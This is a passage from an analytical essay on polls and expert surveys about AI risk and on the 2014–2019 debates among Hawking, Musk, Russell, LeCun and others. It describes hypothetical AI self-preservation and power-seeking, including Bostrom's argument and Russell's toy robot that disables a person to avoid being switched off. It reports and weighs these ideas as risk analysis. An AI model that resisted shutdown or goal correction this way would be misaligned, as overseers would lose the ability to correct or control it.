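| Europe | 38% | 43% | 5% | 15% |
| Middle East | 38% | 33% | 10% | 19% |
| Southeast Asia | 37% | 25% | 17% | 21% |
| Central Asia | 36% | 34% | 13% | 17% |
| South Asia | 31% | 33% | 19% | 17% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 26% | 49% | 6% | 19% |

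Only 38% of people in Europe expected AI mostly to help in the 2019 World Risk Poll, although 68% of EU citizens had called robots and AI good for society in 2017. The gap could reflect differences between the questions rather than a collapse in opinion over two years. Eurobarometer respondents judged each statement separately, and at least 40% of them must have agreed in 2017 both that robots and AI are good for society and that they steal people's jobs. World Risk Poll respondents had to weigh help against harm, and many who held both views evidently expected mostly harm. The World Risk Poll question also described "machines that can think and make decisions", which sound more formidable than ones that help around the house, and it covered 20 years, which leaves room for more to go wrong.

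In the 2019 world poll, 40% of respondents expected AI to mostly help and 30% expected it to mostly harm. The difference is largely due to China, which has about a fifth of the world's adults and where 59% expected help and only 9% expected harm. Without China, the two shares would be roughly equal, at about 35% each. The poll does not explain why Chinese respondents were so optimistic, and Neudert and colleagues leave open whether regional differences come from technology, culture or institutions.

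Occupation mattered much as it had in the European data. Business executives and government officials were the most hopeful, with 47% expecting mostly help and 36% mostly harm. Among construction and manufacturing workers, 35% expected mostly help and 42% mostly harm. Farmers and fishermen were the least likely to expect harm (28%), but 17% of them had no answer.

The regional figures vary in reliability. Response rates ranged from 6% in North America to 80% in Middle and Western Africa, so the North American result depends much more on whether respondents resembled everyone else. In East and South Asia, nearly a fifth of respondents said they did not know, so a low share expecting harm there partly reflects a lack of opinion.

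Nearly half the population in the Americas, and only slightly fewer in Europe, predicted that AI would do net harm when an interviewer raised the subject. This supports a narrower claim than Neudert and colleagues' conclusion that people around the world are concerned about the risks of AI. It does show considerable suspicion, and is stronger evidence of it than any level of agreement about careful management, because these respondents could have chosen "mostly help" instead.

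### Later answers to the same question

Researchers have kept using the management statement since ChatGPT's release, with conflicting results. In early 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, had pollsters put it to 9,350 people in ten European countries. Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues report in *Preliminary Survey Results* that 92% agreed. The share who "totally" agreed was 68%, up from 53% in the 2017 Eurobarometer. They concede that the statement "invites consent", but argue that a rise is still meaningful if the wording stays the same.

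GovAI changed the wording slightly, asking about AI alone. Its survey was also online, and its ten countries included Britain, which had left the Union. Eurobarometer repeated the statement in April and May 2024, in a survey of 26,415 people about AI at work. Agreement had fallen to 84%, with 51% in total agreement. This survey is more comparable to the 2017 one than GovAI's is, because it kept the phrase "robots and artificial intelligence", covered the whole Union and relied mostly on face-to-face interviews. Acquiescence does not help explain why agreement was higher in GovAI's survey, since it tends to be stronger when an interviewer is present.

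In the 2024 wave, the Commission repeated four agree-or-disagree statements from 2017, and agreement with all four fell. Fewer people thought that robots and AI need careful management (down 4 points) or are good for society (down 5, to 63%), but fewer also thought that they steal jobs (down 6, to 66%) or destroy more jobs than they create (down 8, also to 66%). Neither growing trust nor growing fear would explain why agreement fell with both hopeful and gloomy statements. One possibility is that by 2024 more Europeans had used AI, had formed their own opinions about it, and were less inclined to agree with whatever the interviewer read out. If so, some of the agreement with both kinds of statement in earlier waves came from people who had not yet thought much about the subject.

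## The public warnings of 2014 and 2015 and the replies from AI researchers

In late 2014, while Eurobarometer interviewers were asking people about helpful robots, some of the most famous people in science and business were warning that AI could end the human race. Several well-known AI researchers replied that this was fearmongering, or at best a problem for later centuries. The exchange shows what researchers were willing to say about catastrophe under their own names.

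### The warnings in order

On 1 May 2014 the British newspaper The Independent published *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, an article by Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) prompted by a new Johnny Depp film. Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek were physicists, and Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, was co-author of the standard AI textbook. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. Their main complaint was that hardly anyone was preparing for it. They argued that if aliens sent word that they would arrive in a few decades, people would not just promise to leave the lights on, but that this was roughly how people were treating AI.

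That summer the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, whose title is his term for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, read Bostrom, and The Fiscal Times' *Bill Gates Worried About Rise Machines* (2015) traces Musk's worries to Bostrom's work. In October Musk told a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon" and called for international regulation, according to Kedmey's *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* (2014). On 2 December Hawking said in an interview for the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". On 28 January 2015 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, wrote on Reddit that he agreed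 with Musk and did not understand why some people were not concerned, according to Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015).

On 12 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit with Hawking and Musk on its scientific advisory board, released a more restrained open letter. It recommended research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and did not mention extinction. An accompanying twelve-page list of research topics included driverless cars, autonomous weapons, privacy and jobs. It also included how designers could check that a system does what they specified, whether they had specified the right thing, and how to correct the system if they had not. The list ended with the possibility of losing control of a superintelligence.

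Slashdot's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* names Russell as the letter's drafter and first signatory. Thousands of people signed after him, including leading researchers at Google, Facebook and Microsoft. Musk gave $10 million for research. About 300 groups had applied for grants by the end of March, and in July the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects.

### Bostrom's argument

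The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on the problem, set out the core of Bostrom's case in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014). In plain steps, it runs as follows:

1. People will probably be able to build machines far more intelligent than themselves, though nobody knows when.
2. Intelligence does not determine goals. A machine could be brilliant at pursuing any aim, including a pointless one.
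3. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, with greater abilities, and if nobody switches the machine off or changes its goal. A very capable machine would therefore have reason to seek all of these, whatever its goal was.
4. People use resources that the machine could use, and they might try to switch it off. Unless its goal protects them, it has a reason to push them aside.
5. Nobody yet knows how to write a goal that reliably protects them, and the work could take decades, so it should start well before the machine exists.

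MIRI's example is a machine whose goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. More computers would let it calculate more digits, so it has a reason to turn everything within reach into computers and to stop anyone who might interfere, even if it doesn't hate anyone.

Russell gave a mathematical reason for step 5 in November 2014, in a comment that the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Bostrom's group at Oxford, republished. If a system optimises over n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the remaining n − k to extreme values, because nothing in the objective counts against doing so. A system told only to shorten a city's car journeys would accept any amount of noise, pollution and danger to pedestrians to save one more second. The designers could add those three to the objective, but they would also have to think of everything else that matters.

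Most later disagreement was about the move from step 3 to step 4. A machine with a modest goal, or one too weak to overpower anybody, would gain little from fighting people. The argument therefore requires a very capable machine whose goal always rewards more of something. Like Good's warning, it does not depend on such a machine being built soon. Bostrom and Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, expected human-level AI later than the typical expert did in a survey Bostrom had helped to run.

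### The newspaper version

AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) compared Hawking's scenario to the "Terminator" films. Digital Trends' *Elon Musk warns MIT students against ‘summoning the demon’ of AI* reported that Musk wanted oversight to stop machines from "enslaving humanity". The BBC's *Microsoft's Bill Gates insists AI is a threat* illustrated Gates's remarks with stills from three films about AI. TechRadar used the headline *Scared of robots*, although the robots Gates had mentioned would pick fruit and move hospital patients.

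In the Terminator films, a computer system becomes self-aware and makes war on humanity. Bostrom's argument requires no consciousness, anger or metal body, because a program with an internet connection and a badly chosen goal would be enough. Readers who met only the film version could rightly dismiss it because software doesn't feel hatred, but they would miss the practical task his argument gave researchers, which was to find better ways of specifying goals. Headlines also left out the timing, although Gates had said that the trouble would come a few decades after machines had begun doing many useful jobs.

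Musk and Hawking were partly to blame for the impression that they were warning about malevolent AI. Musk's demon metaphor suggested malevolence, although he went on to describe a man who is wrongly sure he can control the demon, which is much closer to Bostrom's point. Hawking said that AI would redesign itself ever faster and that people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. In the remarks the BBC published, he did not explain why the machine's goals would conflict with theirs.

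### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, a member of the 2009 Asilomar panel, was by then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Either might become a serious problem in hundreds of years, but he did not know how to work on it productively now. He thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He pointed out that translation programs had processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime but still translated far worse than people. He was still using the Mars comparison a year later, according to *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016).

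Ng claimed that the problem is remote and that nobody can usefully work on it yet. Russell answered the first claim with an example from physics. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atom, dismissed the idea of extracting useful energy from atoms, and within a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction that would make it possible. Russell chose an extreme case, and it shows only that confident experts are sometimes badly wrong. But leaving a danger alone for a century would be justified only if expert forecasts were more reliable than that.

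Russell thought researchers could already do useful work. He said they were beginning to formulate the questions, and that even fairly unintelligent machines would need goals that match human values to work among people. Musk's $10 million drew 300 applications, which suggests that many groups thought they had something to contribute, although that much money would attract applicants in any field.

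The Mars comparison also holds only if people will have time to react. A colony would fill up gradually and visibly, so the colonists could act once it became crowded. Ng's advice to wait is sensible if AI improves at a similar pace, but there may not be time to react if a machine can redesign itself quickly, as Good had suggested in 1965.

### What a Roomba knows

Rodney Brooks, whose former company iRobot makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thought the alarm came from a misunderstanding of deep learning. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he argued that a program that can label pictures of cats has no idea what a cat is and no aims of its own. The Roomba, which he considered perhaps the most independent robot in the world, circles over a dirty patch until it is clean, but it treats a person like any other obstacle and does not know that houses exist. To be successfully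 malevolent, a machine would need intentions, a direct understanding of the world, hands or tools better than ours, and enough insight into people to outwit them. Engineers had built winged aircraft for over a century before one could land on a branch as birds do, and Brooks thought each of these abilities would be much harder to achieve. He said that thirty years of work might, with spectacular luck, produce a machine with the intentionality of a lizard, and he expected the full set of abilities to take centuries.

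Brooks's description of AI in 2014 is hard to fault. His forecast of "centuries" is weaker, because he also concluded that all predictions of human-level AI were guesses, which would include his own. He cited a study of 95 such predictions, in which experts and non-experts had given much the same answers.

Russell wrote in the comment that FHI republished that the main worry was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". A chess program, for example, can beat an opponent without any awareness that opponents exist. MIRI praised Brooks for dispelling myths about current AI but complained that he had barely addressed Bostrom's argument. MIRI thought both sides were arguing with stereotypes. People who knew AI from films pictured mad scientists with a robot army, while people whose day job was testing image software pictured naive technophobes.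 One of Brooks's points does bear on Bostrom's argument. A machine that cannot outwit people cannot take anything from them, which is a reason to expect the danger late but not to rule it out.

### Whether a machine would seek power

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, came closer to addressing Bostrom's actual argument. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a short essay for Scientific American's website, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate (Zador and LeCun, 2019). Evolution gave animals a survival instinct, and in primates intelligence helped individuals to dominate others. AI systems did not evolve, they wrote, so they will have no such instincts unless somebody builds them in. They pointed to orangutans, which are highly intelligent but live largely solitary lives, and whose females do not seek dominance. The psychologist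 Steven Pinker had made a similar argument in 2014. MIRI replied that Pinker was agreeing with Bostrom that intelligence and goals are separate, but that the danger came from what a machine would do to achieve almost any goal.

Russell answered LeCun and Zador on Facebook with a toy problem, in an exchange transcribed as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person may switch it off before it succeeds, and the robot has a button that disables that person. If the reward is 1 and the probability of being switched off is p, the robot's expected reward is 1 − p if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. Pressing is therefore better whenever p is above zero, even though nobody has given the robot a survival instinct or a desire for power.

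Zador objected that attacking people is risky, because they may retaliate. In the toy problem, this amounts to attaching a penalty, c, to the button, so that it is worth pressing only if p is greater than c. Russell rightly protested that Zador had changed the problem, but such penalties do exist in the real world. Russell's example proves that a goal can by itself give a machine a reason to disable people, but not how often that reason would outweigh the others. Retaliation is less of a threat to a more powerful machine, so c should fall as machines become more capable. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, the AI safety researcher who writes as TurnTrout complains that nobody in the exchange realised they should have been debating how likely it is that seeking power is the best strategy, or that a trained system will learn to seek it.

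LeCun said he understood the logic but thought it mattered only in a fantasy world where engineers were smart enough to build superintelligent machines but stupid enough to give them objectives without safeguards. He argued that designers could write limits into the objective and amend it when something went wrong. If that failed, they could build a second machine solely to neutralise the first. Russell replied with the example of Facebook, LeCun's employer, which used to choose what people saw by maximising clicks and, by LeCun's account, had abandoned that target several years earlier. Russell took this as proof that able engineers do give powerful systems the wrong objective. LeCun saw it as an ordinary case of people noticing bad side effects and correcting them.

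Both sides were right about Facebook, but they disagreed about whether people could still correct a system that had become far more capable than humans. Step 3 of Bostrom's argument is a reason to doubt that they could, because a machine that lets someone replace its goal will do worse at achieving its current one. Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning pioneer at the University of Montreal who moderated the discussion, suggested that the two sides might accept different levels of risk. He wrote that LeCun and Zador seemed satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, and that Russell was not.

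### Present harms and the fear of another winter

Zador and LeCun also argued that the Terminator distracts people from real risks, such as new weapons, lost jobs and rising inequality. Ng likewise thought that jobs were the bigger worry. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier developed this objection furthest in *The Myth Of AI* (2014). He imagined cheap printed drones that kill people, and argued that it would make little difference whether teenagers, terrorists or an algorithm controlled them, because society would have to find a way to stop the drones in any case. He also thought that treating AI as a new kind of creature hid the people behind it, such as the millions of translators who weren't paid when translation programs used their work.

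MIRI answered that people rule the planet because of their intelligence, not their physical equipment. Lanier's example works because all the controllers are about equally intelligent. If one of them could out-plan everyone trying to stop the drones, it would matter a great deal which one was in control. His point about translators holds whether or not superintelligence is possible.

None of these critics offered evidence on whether worry about one danger reduces worry about another. Hawking and colleagues had discussed autonomous weapons and job losses in the same article as superintelligence. By MIRI's count, only a handful of people were working on the safety of advanced AI in 2014, too few to have taken much effort away from anything else.

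Other critics worried about harm to AI research. LeCun had written in 2013 that hype had killed AI four times in five decades, and Lanier blamed overpromising for the AI winters. Warnings about superhuman machines can create hype as easily as promises can. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its 2015 Luddite Award to the people warning of an AI apocalypse, arguing that they would frighten politicians and the public out of supporting research.

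Russell had already written that nobody in the field was calling for regulation of basic research. He wanted AI researchers to treat control as part of their work, as fusion researchers treat containment. This is a good defence of Russell, but it doesn't work well for Musk, who had demanded regulation only weeks earlier. However, Musk was also funding AI research, which suggests he was not a Luddite.

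### How far apart the two sides were

In May 2015 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied to several articles that quoted Ng and LeCun and concluded that real experts were not worried. His post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* listed ten living researchers, plus Turing and Good, who had made strong statements about superhuman machines. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s and thought the risks would start to matter in practice after that. Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning (in which programs learn from rewards), said that future AIs "will not be under our control".

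The list disproves the claim that no serious researcher was worried, but it doesn't show how common the worry was, because Alexander looked for people who had expressed it. He also included anyone who expected superhuman machines soon, whether or not they thought this dangerous. One of the ten, the roboticist Hans Moravec, welcomed such machines as humanity's heirs.

Alexander then argued that the two camps hardly disagreed. The sceptics kept saying that human-level AI was nowhere near and that banning research would be idiotic, and the leading worriers agreed with both points. LeCun thought an AI uprising very unlikely and very distant, but still wanted people to think about it and design precautions. Horvitz, who had co-chaired the Asilomar panel, said he fundamentally did not think people would lose control of AI. Yet he had told an American radio interviewer that the stakes justified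 some work even if the chance was small. On Alexander's reading, everyone wanted a few bright people to make a start without a panic, but the camps disagreed about when to start preparing.

Alexander was right that the sceptics were milder than the headlines. LeCun and Horvitz, for example, were not alarmed but did not rule out the danger. But he understated the differences over facts. Ng and Brooks put the danger centuries away, while Legg thought it might be little more than a decade off. Russell and LeCun disagreed about how hard it would be to control a very capable machine. Alexander himself conceded serious differences over urgency, which depended mostly on whether AI might suddenly improve too fast for anyone to respond.

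The two sides also wanted very different amounts of work. In 2014 MIRI had called the safety of advanced AI a harder problem than managing climate change, and wanted much of the top talent going into climate work, not just a few bright people, to go into AI safety instead. Everyone could support "more research", much as nine in ten Europeans could agree that robots need careful management.

### What the famous names achieved

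When Alexander became interested in AI risk around 2007, people told him to come back once someone other than internet crackpots believed in it. After Hawking, Musk and Gates warned about AI, people objected instead that none of them built it. This was some progress, because people could answer the new objection by listing AI researchers who were worried. Musk also paid for research that few others were funding.

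The warnings also made concern about AI risk less credible among researchers. Brooks opened his essay by complaining about high-profile people "who are in tech but not AI", and journalists set the celebrities against the real experts. A researcher who shared the worry risked seeming to side with ill-informed outsiders against colleagues. LeCun recalled in 2017 that every press article about AI used to come with a picture of the Terminator, though he was seeing fewer by then, according to The A.V. Club's *Facebook's AI head wants us to stop worrying about Terminators*. Similar imagery still appeared in text in 2019, when The Next Web's *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* introduced the argument about coffee and objectives by asking whether AI will "rise up and murder us all".

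The response to the open letter suggests that much of the resistance was to how the warnings were presented. The letter read like a grant proposal, and it won over people who disliked the talk of demons. Its signatories included LeCun and Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who thought one-sided coverage of the risks was maligning the field. But the letter's requests were so modest that a signature was evidence of support for research, not of a belief in catastrophe.

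The donations and signatures are documented, but the loss of credibility is inferred from the tone of the replies, and nobody measured how many researchers avoided safety research because of it. The celebrities probably helped safety research more than they harmed it. They did less for public understanding, because the version of the argument that reached most people was the easiest to refute.

### Where the main figures stood later

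In the 2019 exchange Bengio thought it reasonable to expect that people would learn to give machines the right values, though he was not certain and wanted more research. In 2023, after ChatGPT's release, he became far more worried. So did Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of deep learning, who left Google in order to speak freely and said he no longer believed that machines smarter than people were thirty to fifty years away. That May both men signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio and Tegmark then argued for the reality of the risk in a public debate against LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, which a participant in an online forum reviewed in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk against LeCun and Mitchell?*

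LeCun has kept to his view. *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom*, a 2026 blog post, quotes his proposal for "objective-driven" AI, which by design could only pursue the goals people give it, within safety limits it could not break. Russell's 2019 objection still applies, because people would have to get both the goals and the limits right.

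## The 2012-13 expert survey and the 2016 quarrel over it

Scott Alexander's list of worried researchers did not show how common their view was. Bostrom had already tried to find out while he was writing *Superintelligence*. In 2012 and 2013, he and another philosopher, Vincent Müller, asked AI experts when machines would match people at most jobs and whether this would be good or bad for humanity. Two conference surveys shortly before theirs had only 21 and 35 respondents, respectively.

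Müller and Bostrom reported that experts saw about a one in three chance of a bad outcome. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, published his own survey under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

### Four groups and 170 answers

Müller and Bostrom approached four groups. The first had attended a 2011 conference that Müller organised in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI. The second had come to two Oxford conferences in December 2012 on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with broad abilities rather than a single skill. Müller and Bostrom had organised one and hosted the other. The third group was the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the fourth was the 100 most-cited living authors in AI.

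| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Bad outcome | Extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thessaloniki conference | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 17% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 12% | 24% |
| Greek association | about 250 | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 13% | 6% |
| Most-cited authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 13% | 8% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2040 | 13% | 18% |

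Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine able to do "most human professions" at least as well as a typical person. They coined the term because familiar ones such as "singularity" would have tied the questionnaire to a particular camp. They later thought they should have clarified "most human professions", since it could mean most of the occupations that exist or the ones that most working people have, and a machine might manage one long before the other.

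Respondents were asked to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science and to give the years by which high-level machine intelligence would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The 2040 median was heavily influenced by participants in the AGI conferences, who made up the largest group and also had a median of 2040. The other three groups had medians between 2048 and 2050.

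Another reason the 90% date is probably too early is that Müller and Bostrom left out of the calculation the 28 people (16.5%) who ticked a box to say that HLMI would never become 90% likely. Counting them as later than any date, as their answer implies, would probably have moved the median past 2075.

Respondents then estimated how likely machines were to greatly surpass every person in most professions within 30 years of HLMI. The median estimate was 90% at the AGI conferences and 50% among the most-cited authors. Yet the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) presented the most-cited authors as expecting superintelligence to follow within a few decades. That group had only 29 respondents, and at least half of them had put the chance at 50% or lower.

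### Where "one in three" came from

For the last question, respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". On average they gave 13% to "on balance bad" and 18% to "extremely bad", which add up to 31%, the "one in three" in the summary. The most-cited authors' averages were 13% and 8%, for a total of 21%.

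The overall figure depends on how many people from each group replied. The conference groups were 36% of those invited but supplied 115 of the 170 answers, or 68%. If each group's total for the two bad outcomes counts in proportion to its answers, the result is

(43 × 35% + 72 × 36% + 26 × 19% + 29 × 21%) ÷ 170 ≈ 31%.

Weighting the groups by the number of people invited instead gives 25%. This would have been the average if everyone had replied and the non-respondents in each group had answered like the respondents.

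Almost all of the difference between the groups was over existential catastrophe. The conference-goers gave it a 22% probability on average, while the other two groups, who mostly did technical work, gave it 7%. For an ordinary bad outcome, the averages were 14% and 13%.

Expecting AI sooner does not explain why the conference-goers were more pessimistic. Many people at Thessaloniki were critical of large claims for AI, and their median date was close to that of the most-cited authors, but they still put the chance of catastrophe at 18%. People who travel to a conference on the theory or impact of AI may have thought harder about its dangers than a specialist in image recognition. They may also have gone because they were already worried, and the survey cannot separate these explanations.

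The 18% is the average probability the experts gave for a catastrophe, not the share of them who expected one. Müller and Bostrom published only means for this question, so a few very worried people could have raised the figure a good deal. They also presented the answers as views on superintelligence, although they had asked about HLMI, which need only match a typical worker.

A reader commenting on Slashdot's *What AI Experts Think About the Existential Risk of AI* objected that the question assumed the machine would exist. It did, so 31% is the chance of a bad outcome if high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives. The reader also doubted that any of the experts thought such a machine likely. That is wrong at least for HLMI, since only seven of the 170 said that its probability would never reach 50%.

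### The people who did not reply

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since 1965, had given a keynote speech at Thessaloniki. He wrote back that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire", because he thought any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. If many of the others who did not answer it agreed with him, the published dates are too early.

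To check whether non-respondents expected later dates, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random from the Thessaloniki and most-cited groups and urged them by personal email to respond. Only three did, so the views of the other 25 remained unknown. Of the three, the two from the most-cited group expected HLMI earlier than their group's median, and the one from Thessaloniki expected it later. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected later dates, but they admitted that the sample was very small.

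The invitation may have put sceptics off. It asked people to reply even if they found the exercise "futile or misguided", but it also told the most-cited authors that the results would go into Bostrom's book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. Naming the book partly defeated the purpose of choosing a neutral term.

Still, some respondents were well outside Bostrom's circle. Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the Asilomar panel, called recent successes "exciting and somewhat concerning" in a signed comment in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*. He thought progress in the field was accelerating.

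### Etzioni's one question

Etzioni suspected that researchers outside the AGI community would be more cautious. In March 2016 the AAAI, the society behind the Asilomar panel, sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, who usually have at least ten years of significant work when they are chosen. Eighty (41%) replied, including Geoffrey Hinton and Rodney Brooks.

The survey consisted of one question. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" and asked when we would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the answers:

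| When | Share of the 80 replies |
|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 0% |
| 10 to 25 years away | 7.5% |
| More than 25 years away | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

That September, in *MIT Technology Review*, Etzioni added the last two rows together and wrote that, for about 92% of the fellows, superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He concluded that few experts believed AI was a threat to humanity. He also printed some of the fellows' comments, which BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* reproduces. One fellow thought superintelligence would most likely take centuries, "but not never". Another called Bostrom "a professional scare monger" and was tempted to call him the Donald Trump of AI.

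Most fellows chose "more than 25 years", the answer that someone would have had to tick whether they expected superintelligence in 2045 or in 2500. Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, writes that many would have said several centuries if the survey had let them. That may be true, but the survey didn't offer that option, so its results can't show how many would have chosen it.

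### Dafoe and Russell's reply

Stuart Russell had chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey and was surprised to be counted among the people who saw no threat. He replied in the same magazine with Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale. Their reply, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, began by pointing out that Etzioni had not addressed Bostrom's argument, which does not depend on a very capable machine being built soon.

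Their second point was the most damaging. Etzioni had written about whether experts considered AI a threat without asking any of them. Müller and Bostrom had asked, and Dafoe and Russell reported that more than half of the most-cited respondents gave a probability of at least 15% to the two bad outcomes combined. The group's average of 21% was therefore not due to one or two pessimists. However, only 29 of the 100 authors responded, so more than half could be as few as 15 people.

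They then argued that the two surveys' answers agreed about timing. The most-cited authors' median date for an even chance of HLMI was 2050, 34 years after Etzioni's survey, and superintelligence would come later still. A person with those expectations who could tick only one box would tick "more than 25 years". According to FHI, Bostrom's institute, a more detailed analysis accompanying the reply also found the results similar.

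This is correct, but the agreement is not very impressive, since one of Etzioni's answer options covered everything after 2041. The surveys may differ in how many respondents rejected the possibility outright. A quarter of the fellows said "never", compared with 4% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents for a 50% chance of HLMI and 16.5% for a 90% chance. This must be partly because Etzioni asked about a machine smarter than the best human brains, which is a much higher bar than a machine that can do most jobs as well as a typical person.

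Finally, Dafoe and Russell argued that a danger is still real even if it is more than 25 years away. By Etzioni's logic, they wrote, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They also rejected his complaint that gloomy predictions overlook the benefits of AI, arguing that engineers who study how a nuclear power station might melt down are not forgetting that it produces electricity.

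The comparison with climate change is imperfect. Today's emissions add to later warming, so waiting does harm that scientists can estimate. Neither survey had a question about the harm from delaying work on controlling AI. Still, a distant date alone does not show that this work can safely wait, and neither Etzioni's article nor the reassurances from Stone's group that year filled that gap.

Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016, in a note the editors placed below the reply. He apologised for quoting the comparison with Trump, and said Bostrom had accepted a separate apology by email. He agreed with his critics that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work and that scientists should judge claims about AI risk by data. He maintained that his article had offered "unique data on this topic", but did not answer the objection that he had never asked about a threat.

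The two sides disagreed less than their headlines suggested. Etzioni told Carmichael that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" over 50 or 100 years, but that he rejected the sense of urgency. In a later article, summarised in the forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni*, he suggested watching for signs that advanced AI was coming, such as fully self-driving cars and AI doctors. Watching for signs justifies waiting better than a predicted date does, provided that the signs appear early enough to leave time for the work.

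The quarrel also shows how surveys of one profession could produce both headlines. A researcher could tick "more than 25 years" for Etzioni and give Müller and Bostrom a 20% chance of a bad outcome without contradiction. The first answer suggests that the researcher sees little need to act now, and the second expresses a suspicion that AI could turn out badly. Etzioni's article treated the first as if it ruled out the second.

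### Walsh's larger sample

In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, criticized both surveys. He objected that only 29 of Müller and Bostrom's respondents were leading experts and that the AGI group was predisposed to predict early dates. He thought Etzioni's question was too ambiguous, and its answers too coarse, to support many conclusions.

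In January and February 2017 he put the HLMI question to 200 authors from two selective AI conferences and to 101 roboticists, who were either fellows of a professional society or authors from a leading robotics conference. For comparison, he asked 548 readers of The Conversation, a news site written largely by academics. These readers had followed a link from an article about a poker-playing program. Before answering, everyone judged which of 70 occupations were likely to be automated in the next two decades. The last two columns of this table show Müller and Bostrom's medians.

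| Chance of HLMI | AI researchers, 2017 | Roboticists, 2017 | Readers, 2017 | All respondents, 2012–13 | Most-cited authors, 2012–13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2035 | 2033 | 2026 | 2022 | 2024 |
| 50% | 2061 | 2065 | 2039 | 2040 | 2050 |
| 90% | 2109 | 2118 | 2060 | 2075 | 2070 |

Walsh noted that Müller and Bostrom's respondents were closer to his lay readers than to his experts. The two groups' 50% dates match almost exactly, though the AGI group accounts for much of the match. The most-cited authors' date of 2050 falls midway between those of Walsh's readers and his AI researchers, so the choice of sample explains only about half of the 21 years between the two surveys' main results. The questionnaire's form may explain some of the rest, since people who have just considered whether a machine could do each of 70 jobs may be more aware of what it would still have to learn.

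The survey answers do not support dates as precise as 2109 and 2118. Respondents chose from a list of years that ended at 2100, followed only by "after 2100" and "never". Walsh estimated medians by interpolating between the two nearest dates, but the list had no date after 2100 to interpolate towards. The answers show only that more than half of the experts thought HLMI was less than 90% likely by 2100.

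Walsh also gave no response rate for any group, and he sent questionnaires to roboticists until at least 100 had replied. Readers can therefore judge non-response better in Müller and Bostrom's survey than in his, although his sample of experts is larger. His non-experts had chosen to read about AI, and 85% of them had a university degree, so they were not typical of the public.

Those readers expected HLMI sooner than the experts did, and they also thought more occupations were at risk of automation. On average they put 36.5 of the 70 at risk, compared with 31.1 for the AI researchers and 29.0 for the roboticists. The gap was widest for economists, whose work 39% of the readers and 12% of the experts thought likely to be automated, according to AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey*. Across the groups, people who expected HLMI later also thought fewer jobs were at risk.

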